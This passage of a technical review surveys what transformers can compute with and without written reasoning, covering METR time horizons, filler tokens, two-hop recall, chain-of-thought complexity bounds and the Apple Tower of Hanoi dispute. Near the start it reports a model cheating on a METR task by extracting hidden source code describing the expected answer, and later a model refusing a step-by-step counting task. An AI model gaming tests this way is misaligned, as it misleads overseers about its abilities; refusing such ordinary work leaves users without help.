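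METR's own estimates are also less certain than they look. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and that the tasks are too artificial to be a good guide to real work. These objections matter more for claims about jobs than for growth rates, since the same flaws affect old and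 new models alike. They could still distort the trend if the human times are especially unreliable for long tasks.

In a further METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe model capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, is about one working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they continue the earlier trend.

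Astra also departed from the no-CoT trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes running the same 43-benchmark suite on the new model. Astra nearly solved the whole suite, so its horizon is hard to determine. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics questions.

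Ward and colleagues had projected about 7 minutes for 2028 and 25 for 2030. Their data ended in April 2026, and OpenAI began to release Astra that September. Starting from three minutes, even the fastest growth in their interval would have given less than six minutes by then. The forecast specified the test, the success rate and the ban on written reasoning, so it was wrong because the trend didn't continue, not because it confused different limits.

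The largest improvements included tasks that need serial reasoning, such as puzzles and chains of lookups. A deeper forward pass would help with these tasks, and Astra may be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. But better training could produce the same pattern, and the test scores can't separate the two explanations. Assuming a 40-hour working week, Astra's two horizons still differ by a factor of about 60 to 160. Written reasoning, tools and persistence still matter a great deal, but it is no longer safe to assume that what a model can do without them grows slowly.

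### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some models answer better if meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, comes between the question and the answer. These filler tokens are the same for every question, so they contain no hints or intermediate results.

Earlier models didn't seem to benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with dots and found no improvement. Later work showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for that purpose. Greenblatt then found that recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, performed better with filler even without such training.

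Brauer and colleagues extended this to open models, and Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. A selection of their results shows how uneven the effect is:

| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Recalled number plus a given number | 54% | 72% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
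| Kimi K2 | Sum of two recalled numbers | 27% | 36% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Five to seven nested operations | 46% | 57% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Product of two four-digit numbers | 72% | 82% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Five to seven nested operations | 35% | 33% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Product of two four-digit numbers | 71% | 78% | Baherwani and colleagues |
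| GLM-5 | Product of two four-digit numbers | 42% | 39% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Filler tokens can help because they give the model more room to work in parallel, although, like the blank tokens in the theory, they add no serial depth. For example, to answer "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" without filler, the model has few positions in which to recall 74 and 6 and add them. With filler, it can recall 74 at one dot and 6 at another, and the position that produces the answer can collect both and add them to get 80.

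Brauer and colleagues found this arrangement inside DeepSeek V3. They translated the hidden state at each layer and position into the tokens it most resembled. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

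To test whether the model used the results stored at the filler dots, researchers copied them from one question into another. The two questions in each pair added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. After the copying, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second question. In 13% of cases, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

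The equations are harder for this explanation to account for, because their steps depend on one another. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then computing 3da − 79 means going from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions. The intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they did without filler, but across many positions instead of one. The model evidently had enough layers for many of the questions it got wrong without filler, so a wrong immediate answer doesn't show that a model ran out of depth.

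This argument also holds when the model writes the dots itself. Each dot then takes a separate forward pass, but a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer for the next pass to build on. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words, it wrote the dots itself in 71% of attempts, and 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%.

Other experiments suggest that filler does more than give the model room to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any preceding text, including the question. The filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples, even though the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions. The added tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention. The type of filler also matters. In the same model, the types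 that hurt most without worked examples helped most when the prompt contained five or ten worked examples.

This sensitivity makes it hard to tell when models gained the ability. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to gain more than larger ones. Newer models may be better at using filler for calculation, but the 2023 result could also be partly due to the choice of dots, tasks and prompts.

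Greenblatt found that repeating the question can help too. This may be because each word in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, including words that come later in the question. In Chen and colleagues' lookup problem, for example, the second copy of the tables would come after the first copy of the query, which would remove an obstacle for a shallow decoder without adding a layer.

### Combining recalled facts

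Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps of recall, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Models often know both facts but can't answer the combined question without first writing out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied whether this is a basic limitation. They called the failure the "two-hop curse" in an earlier version of the paper.

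A correct answer about real people and songs is weak evidence that a model combined two facts, because the combined fact may have been in its training data. One experiment therefore trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also contained the combined question with its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. The test used the other 243.

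The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than guessing a city at random. The order in which a model stores its facts does not seem to explain this failure. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread randomly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy was far below half. Balesni and colleagues also trained the facts about marriages into lower layers and those about birthplaces into higher ones, and the models still failed.

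In other conditions, the same models could combine two invented facts, provided both had appeared in the same training document or both were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned naturally. After training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. So even the models that failed could do two steps of recall in a forward pass, and a claim that language models can't do this would have been false. Their failure depended on how they had acquired the facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial training setup can produce spurious failures and that memorised answers can produce spurious successes.

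The layers can still limit how well models answer some questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Brauer et al., 2026) summarises evidence that models often find the linking fact but then fail to use it in higher layers. In one experiment it reviews, researchers copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Copying lets the linking fact pass through some of the layers a second time. The improvement suggests that, in these cases, the model had found the linking fact only after the layers where it could have looked up the next one.

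Three-step questions are harder, but newer models can answer some of them. Brauer and colleagues cite Greenblatt's finding that Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of them correct when it answered immediately, and 34% with 300 counting tokens before the answer.

### Memorised answers, unusual formats and long answers

Memorisation is a problem for any test that uses real facts, and Ward and colleagues concede that their benchmarks include some questions that test only recall. Invented facts avoid the problem, as do large sets of arithmetic questions. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model is unlikely to have read the products of more than a small fraction of them. It can still recall parts of such a calculation, so a correct product doesn't show that it computed every step.

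The unusual format, by contrast, can make models seem less capable than they are. Developers train reasoning models to think in writing first, and a request for only the answer may confuse them. Ward and colleagues therefore treat the horizons they report as lower bounds. Format also affected Qwen3.5-397B, which multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 91% of the time in Baherwani and colleagues' own setup. With lists of animals or colors as filler, its accuracy fell to almost zero, and it gave long answers instead of short ones.

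Outsiders also can't fully verify that a closed model isn't reasoning before it answers. On the nested arithmetic, Baherwani and colleagues measured 23% for GPT-5.2 and 99.8% for GPT-5.5, both without filler. They had switched off reasoning for both models, but they couldn't write the start of the reply through OpenAI's interface or control how the provider ran the models. The jump may be real progress, but it is so large that it should be confirmed under stricter conditions. Baherwani and colleagues advise against using their figures to rank models.

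It is less clear what a test measures when the answer takes several tokens. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which a model usually writes over several forward passes, so each pass has to work out only the next few digits. Ward and colleagues found that their doubling time stayed roughly the same when they added longer answers and tasks with several turns, so these extra passes probably didn't create the trend. They matter more for the horizon of an individual model. For example, a model that may answer with a program can store an intermediate result in a variable on one line and use it on the next, which lets it write down part of its work even when a chain of thought isn't allowed.

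## How many written steps a problem needs

A model can get past the depth limit of a single forward pass by writing down intermediate results, because each new pass runs all the layers again and can build on those results. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out a chain of up to 80,000 layer computations, each using the result of the one before.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output, even if each gate depends on the one before it. To write the next token, the model needs the next gate's type and which earlier bits go into it. The numbers that mark each position in the text store this information. Attention fetches the bits, and the small network in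 the layer applies the gate.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem in which the answer is a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote down the order after each step solved it well, even with few layers. To test whether the written orders helped only by giving the models more to learn from, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders but did not let them read their predictions back. These models mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. So the benefit came from reading the results back, not just from the extra training information.

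### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial length

How much a model gains from writing depends on how fast the number of written tokens t grows with the input length n. Let CoT(t) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where TIME(t) is the class of problems that a simple computer can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The upper bound is quadratic because the model processes n + t positions, and each of them looks back at up to n + t others.

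If the number of written tokens t grows only in proportion to log n, the model gains little. For example, if the model writes 20 tokens and chooses each from only two options, it could write about a million different texts. A circuit can check all of them at once, testing whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer in that text. When t is logarithmic, the number of possible texts is polynomial in n, so the circuit keeps a constant depth and a polynomial size. With n tokens, the argument fails because the circuit would have to check exponentially many texts.

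Papers state this result differently. Merrill and Sabharwal place the problems a model can solve in logarithmically many steps within L, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with working memory proportional to log n. Li and colleagues place them within TC0, or within AC0 if the model's precision is constant. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives TC0 and cites both papers for it. These bounds are compatible because TC0 lies inside L. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound is looser because their proof keeps the written text in memory. Checking all possible texts would give the TC0 bound for their model too, since a single pass of it is in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that logarithmically many steps might be enough for the hardest problems in L, but given the TC0 bound, this can be true only if TC0 equals L.

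With a linear number of steps, a transformer can recognise every regular language, which covers the cup problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses n + 1 tokens, one for the machine's state after each input symbol and one for the answer. Each pass needs only the state the model has just written and the next input symbol. But by the bound above, a linear number of steps covers only problems that take at most quadratic time, up to logarithmic factors that the survey leaves out. Nobody knows a method that fast for parsing every context-free language, a kind of language with nested structure, like brackets in a formula.

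With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include finding a path through a network and solving systems of linear equations. But the number of steps can still be very large. If a problem needs n³ tokens for an input of length n, an input of length 1,000 needs a billion tokens.

The two papers make different assumptions:

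| | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Equal weight on the highest-scoring positions, none elsewhere | Softmax, as in real models |
| Precision | About log n bits | Constant, or about log n bits for the TC0 result |
| Weights | The same for every input length | May differ for each input length |
| Logarithmic steps | Within L | Within AC0 or TC0 |
| Linear steps | All regular languages | All regular languages |
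| Polynomial steps | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

P/poly is larger than P only because it allows a separate circuit for each input length, and Li and colleagues likewise allow a separate model for each length. Their TC0 result also assumes fixed-point numbers, and they leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which real models use. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need two small changes to the standard design: a position can't attend to itself, and a layer can normalise a chosen part of its input separately. Their upper bounds hold without these changes.

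### Simulating a Turing machine

The lower bound in Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t), comes from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that theorists usually use to measure time. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine, through a fixed table of rules, the new state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves.

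The transformer never writes out the whole tape. Each token records only one step: the new state, the symbol written and the move. Before it can write the next token, the model has to work out which symbol is now under the head:

1. Add up all past moves to recover the position of the head.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was on that cell.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been on that cell, read the original input.

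Suppose the head starts on cell 1, writes A and moves right. It then writes B on cell 2 and moves right, and writes C on cell 3 and moves left. The head's position is now 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. It last wrote on cell 2 at the second step, so the symbol under the head is B. The model takes the state from the latest token, applies the rule for that state and B, and writes the result as its next token.

The first two steps are harder for a transformer than they look, because attention computes averages rather than sums. At position i in the text, the model gets h/i instead of the head position h, and the denominator changes with every token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with normalisation, which removes the common factor 1/i and turns every visit to cell h into the same list of four numbers:

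(h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

To compare two cells q and k, attention multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This score equals 1 only if q = k, so the highest scores go to earlier visits to the same cell, and an extra term selects the latest visit. For cells 2 and 3, the score is 0.990. For cells 100 and 101, it differs from 1 by about five billionths, too small a difference for a standard 32-bit number to represent. The proof therefore needs precision that grows with the length of the text, and attention that puts all its weight on the highest score.

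*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a construction that works with ordinary softmax attention and low precision. The model writes the head's position in binary at regular intervals and uses one layer for each move since the last written position. It finds the last visit to the current cell by binary search, with one layer for each bit. The number of layers and the width grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time, but an estimated 16 bits of precision are enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The number of written tokens is still proportional to the number of machine steps.

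A long simulation can also outgrow the context window. The model can avoid this by periodically writing a summary of the tape and the machine's state, and continuing from the summary alone. The total number of tokens remains proportional to the machine's running time, but each stretch of text needs to be only about as long as the used part of the tape. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer transformer in this way to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku, using only puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens without summaries. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each needed between one and nine million tokens.

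### Lower bounds on the length of reasoning

The simulations show how many tokens are enough, but not whether fewer would be. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound partly answers this. If a problem takes at least n⁶ steps on any ordinary computer, a transformer needs roughly n³ tokens, because with fewer, an ordinary computer could solve the problem faster by simulating the transformer. Problems this hard exist, but *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly any specific problems have a proven time bound of this kind.

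Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved lower bounds on chain-of-thought length directly for a restricted kind of transformer. In these transformers, each attention head reads only the position with the highest score, a rule called unique hard attention. The number of layers and heads is fixed, but the width may grow. They proved, for example, that computing parity (whether a list of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones) requires a chain of thought that grows at least in proportion to the length of the list.

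A single head that reads one position at a time can still check whether a list consists entirely of ones, by looking for a zero, even though every bit matters. The proof therefore needs more than that limit on reading, so it fixes some of the input bits in a way that makes all the heads attend to them. Each number inside the model then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n. With L layers, H heads per layer and T written tokens, at most about c·H·L·T of these bits can influence the text. If T grows more slowly than n, a long enough list has bits that influence nothing. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so one of the two answers is wrong.

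The same method shows that hard-attention transformers can recognise any regular language in AC0 without writing any intermediate tokens. For every other regular language, the number of tokens they need grows at least linearly with the input length. The cup problem is outside AC0, so this linear bound applies to it.

Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to write the running parity of lists of up to 500 bits. The transformers still succeeded when they wrote only about every third value. Writing dots instead of values helped much less. To compute the parity of n bits, a transformer with hard attention would need a number of dots that grows faster than any power of n.

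Tomlinson and colleagues use a different restriction, which limits how much information can move through the model. If one cuts the input at any point, the part before the cut can pass on only a fixed number of bits, and later positions can look up only a fixed number of its tokens. Together, the two papers give the following lower bounds, where a dash means that the paper doesn't cover the problem:

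| Problem | Tokens needed with hard attention | Tokens needed with limited information flow |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd or even? | Proportional to n | None |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | – | Proportional to n |
| What is the median of n numbers? | Proportional to n | – |
| What is the middle digit of a product of two n-digit binary numbers? | Proportional to n | – |
| Do two of the numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | – | Proportional to n |
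| Is there a path between two points in a network with E connections and V points? | Proportional to E·log V | Proportional to E |

The two bounds for networks differ only because Amiri and colleagues write each point as a binary number, which makes the input longer by a factor of log V. Both bounds are linear in the length of the input.

The results for parity, by contrast, conflict. Parity is easy when information flow is limited, because the first part of the list can pass on its own parity as a single bit. A majority vote is hard under the same limit, because the count takes more bits as the list grows. But a single threshold gate can compute a majority vote, so a model based on TC0 needs no written steps for it.

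Estimates for the cup problem differ in the same way. Seven bits are enough to record which of the 120 orders the cups are in, so under limited information flow the cups need no written steps. That model measures how much information moves, not how many steps depend on one another. With hard attention, the cups need a linear number of tokens. The answer for softmax attention with a fixed number of layers lies in between. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a logarithmic number of tokens isn't enough. But Li and colleagues also show that if a model's width grows polynomially, it can simulate a constant-depth threshold circuit with each token. Such a circuit can look up the combined effect of about log n swaps, so on the order of n / log n tokens are enough.

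Amiri and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply only to hard attention and to the worst case. They leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to solve the same problems in practice with a number of tokens that grows more slowly than the input. A lower bound of this kind therefore doesn't show that a commercial model must write a certain number of tokens.

For some problems, the number of written steps needed depends on something other than the size of the input. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that k tokens are enough to follow k pointers through a table of any size. The number of steps also depends on the method. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes on the order of n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues give a written method based on the Fourier transform that takes only n·log n.

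### A thousand swaps

Suppose the list in the cup problem has 1,000 swaps. If the model writes the new order after every swap and each line takes ten tokens, the whole solution takes 10,000 tokens. Other methods need far fewer:

| Method | Written tokens before the answer |
|---|---|
| New order after every swap, ten tokens a line | 10,000 |
| New order after every third swap, ten tokens a line | About 3,300 |
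| New order after every swap, one token a line | 1,000 |
| Merging all swaps within a single pass | None |

The model could write each line as one token only if its vocabulary had a token for each of the 120 orders. If each swap were a single symbol, a model with suitable weights would need 45 layers to merge everything in one pass, four per doubling plus five.

None of the theorems requires 10,000 tokens. They describe how the length grows and ignore constant factors, so they don't distinguish between the first three rows of the table. The linear lower bound of Amiri and colleagues also sets no meaningful minimum at this size. With 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, H·L is 5,120, so even if c were only 1, their argument would allow a single written token to depend on more than 1,000 swaps.

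The 10,000-token figure therefore depends on the method and notation. A model that uses this method and fails with a budget of 8,000 tokens could succeed with 2,000 more, or by writing each step in fewer tokens.

### More steps than the model was given

Let T(n) be the smallest number of written tokens with which a given model solves problems of size n at the accuracy a tester demands. Three ceiling claims that sound alike then come apart:

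- The model can't solve the problem in its head: T(n) is greater than zero.
- The model needs more steps than it was given: T(n) is greater than the token budget B.
- The model can't solve the problem at all: no number of tokens is enough.

The claim about the token budget concerns the length of the written reasoning. It doesn't follow from a limit on one forward pass, since a model that can't answer immediately may need only 50 tokens to reach the answer. It also doesn't imply a limit in principle, since a larger budget would remove the failure. One can test the claim by changing the budget B while keeping the model and problems the same.

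Tomlinson and colleagues did roughly this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave it lists and networks of increasing size, up to 101 numbers or points, with 500 questions at each size. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew about linearly with size. They then switched off the hidden reasoning and told the model to reason in its visible answer in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the network problem and the problem of finding two matching numbers, 50 and 100 words only partly improved its accuracy. With 200 words it was nearly perfect even at the largest size, so its failures at 50 words came from the limit on length. But an instruction about length can also change how a model approaches a problem, so this is a less clean test than cutting off its output.

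How much a larger budget helps depends on how T(n) grows. If T(n) is proportional to n, doubling the budget doubles the largest n the model can handle. If T(n) grows like 2ⁿ, doubling the budget adds only one to n. In that case, a claim about length can hold for every practical budget, even though the model could solve the problem with enough text.

If a model still fails with plenty of tokens, the cause may be mistakes along the way or a method it never learned. The theorems about what written steps make possible can't exclude either, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions "do not directly imply transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively". The upper bounds apply however a model is trained, because it can't learn what no weights can express.

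This gap can be large even on a simple task. To decide whether a list has more ones than zeros, a model only has to keep a running count. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count step by step in its visible answer, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. With hidden reasoning switched on, it solved the task almost perfectly.

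## Token budgets and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed to solve some simple puzzles above a certain size, even though the models had most of their tokens left. Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write down their answers. If the critics were right, the study showed only that T(n), the number of tokens a model needs for a puzzle of size n, was greater than the budget B. But "budget" can refer to several limits, and a model can reach one while staying well below the others.

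### Four limits called a budget

The output cap applies to each response separately, while the context window includes the prompt as well as the response. Over many turns, a conversation can therefore fill the window even if every response stays under the cap.

Total inference compute adds up over all attempts, so a tester with 64,000 tokens to spend can pay for one attempt of that length or ten attempts of 6,400. The short attempts are useless if a correct answer takes 10,000 tokens. But if a correct answer is short and the model finds it only some of the time, repetition helps a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

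1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 20% and k = 10, this comes to 89%. Researchers call this measure pass@k. In practice, someone still has to recognise the correct attempt, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will help.

A model can also end a response on its own by producing a special end marker as its next token. Its training determines how likely that marker is at each point, so the model may stop after 5,000 tokens under a cap of 64,000, even if the task requires more.

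| Limit | What sets it | Typical sign of failure | How a tester can relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | The developer or tester | The text breaks off at the cap | Raise the cap, or ask for the answer in parts |
| Context window | The developer | No room for further turns | Start a new prompt from the current state |
| Total inference compute | The tester's spending | No correct answer among the attempts | Pay for more or longer attempts |
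| The model's own stopping point | Training | A short reply with an incomplete answer | Ask for short pieces, or tell the model to continue |

### The Apple experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same. Standard mathematics tests don't allow this, and models may have seen the questions in training. For example, people did better on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, while the models did worse, perhaps because they had already read the older questions. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles:

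| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first peg to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one free space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n |
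| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. It also tested o3-mini at two levels of effort and a smaller version of R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per response, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each move. A single illegal move counted as failure, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

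On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Shojaee and colleagues also compared the models at equal total inference compute, counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Both kinds of model still failed on the large puzzles, even when the tokens were spent on more attempts.

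A model that fails all 25 attempts could still succeed occasionally. With an 11% success rate, it would fail 25 times in a row about one time in twenty. But the drop from high accuracy on smaller puzzles is too steep to be bad luck.

The reasoning models produced longer responses as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most responses were far below the token limit. This decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

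Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's written reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, correct solutions tended to come late, after many wrong ones. With eight or more discs, the reasoning contained almost no correct solutions.

In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The researchers expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than finding one. But in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The Hanoi result is more informative because the Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends, so following it can take far more steps than the solution has moves.

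Shojaee and colleagues infer from these results that reasoning models have an "inherent compute scaling limit" and write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, but the conclusion still goes well beyond the data. A fundamental barrier would also apply to models that nobody had built yet, whereas the experiments show only that a handful of models did not solve certain puzzles under certain conditions, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "cannot".

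### How many discs fit under the cap

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 10 June 2025), argued that solutions to the Hanoi puzzles exceeded the models' output caps at the same sizes where accuracy collapsed. "C. Opus" is evidently Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and A. Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Their first calculation contained a serious error. It assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step, at about five tokens per move. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves:

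T(n) ≈ 5(2ⁿ − 1)² + C,

where C is a constant for the rest of the text. From this formula Opus and Lawsen derived a limit of seven or eight discs for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. But Apple's prompt asked for complete solutions, so a model had no need to repeat the list after each move. The formula also conflicts with the results. It gives about 325,000 tokens for eight discs, five times the cap, and yet DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles in Apple's tests.

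Lawsen corrected the error in a revised version, which assumes ten tokens per move and puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen also concedes there that the collapse came at fewer discs. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) still used the old formula in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, and they left out a square root when converting tokens into discs. Without the square root, the calculation gives 13 discs, but they report seven or eight.

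With ten tokens per move, a single list of the shortest solution takes this much of a 64,000-token cap:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) estimate 12 tokens per move in *BeyondBench*, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. At that rate, eight discs take 3,060 tokens. The exact rate hardly matters, because anywhere between about 8 and 15 tokens per move, the longest list of moves that fits under the cap is the one for 12 discs.

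Drafts matter more, because Apple's prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they considered a possible solution in their reasoning. A model that writes one full draft and then the final answer needs about 82,000 tokens for 12 discs, so that puzzle no longer fits under the token cap. At eight discs, the cap leaves room for 25 copies of the list. A model could still reach the cap through repeated drafts or a long search, but Shojaee and colleagues found that most responses ended well short of it.

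They also found that the first wrong move came early in the list. With eight discs, it was typically around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten discs, around move 100 out of 1,023. A model that ran out of tokens would produce a list that was correct up to the point where it stopped.

A larger token cap extends the range only slightly. At ten tokens per move, GPT-6 Astra's cap of 128,000 tokens is enough for 13 discs instead of 12.

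### River crossings without a solution

Opus and Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzles was stronger. Apple's tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These have no solution, but the scoring program counted every attempt at them as a failure. Opus and Lawsen compare this to penalising a program for correctly reporting that a problem has no solution. They also claim, without evidence, that the models scored zero because they had recognised the puzzles as impossible.

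The versions that have a solution are known. Any number of pairs can cross in a boat that holds four or more people. At most five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three, and at most three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two.

The unsolvable puzzles and the output cap don't explain the whole result, because the models Apple tested mostly failed from three pairs on. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings with a boat for two, which is short enough to fit within the output cap, but Claude typically made an illegal move after about four.

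### What the Apple researchers changed

Shojaee and colleagues answered the critics in an appendix to a later version. They removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, which don't fit under the token cap, and limited River Crossing to at most five pairs. They say they limited River Crossing because puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They don't say outright that the earlier River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution.

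They also tested whether random choices between tokens had caused the collapse. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a long list gives them many chances to pick a bad one. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs. With the usual random choices, it solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Randomness therefore wasn't the main cause, and it helped a little. The individual steps may still have been unreliable, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

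Shojaee and colleagues also changed the experiment in which they gave the models an algorithm. Critics had suggested that the Hanoi algorithm didn't help because the models already knew it, so the researchers added Checker Jumping, which they considered less familiar. The version they published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS adds results for another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. In its abstract, they still report a "complete accuracy collapse" and say that the models had an adequate token budget.

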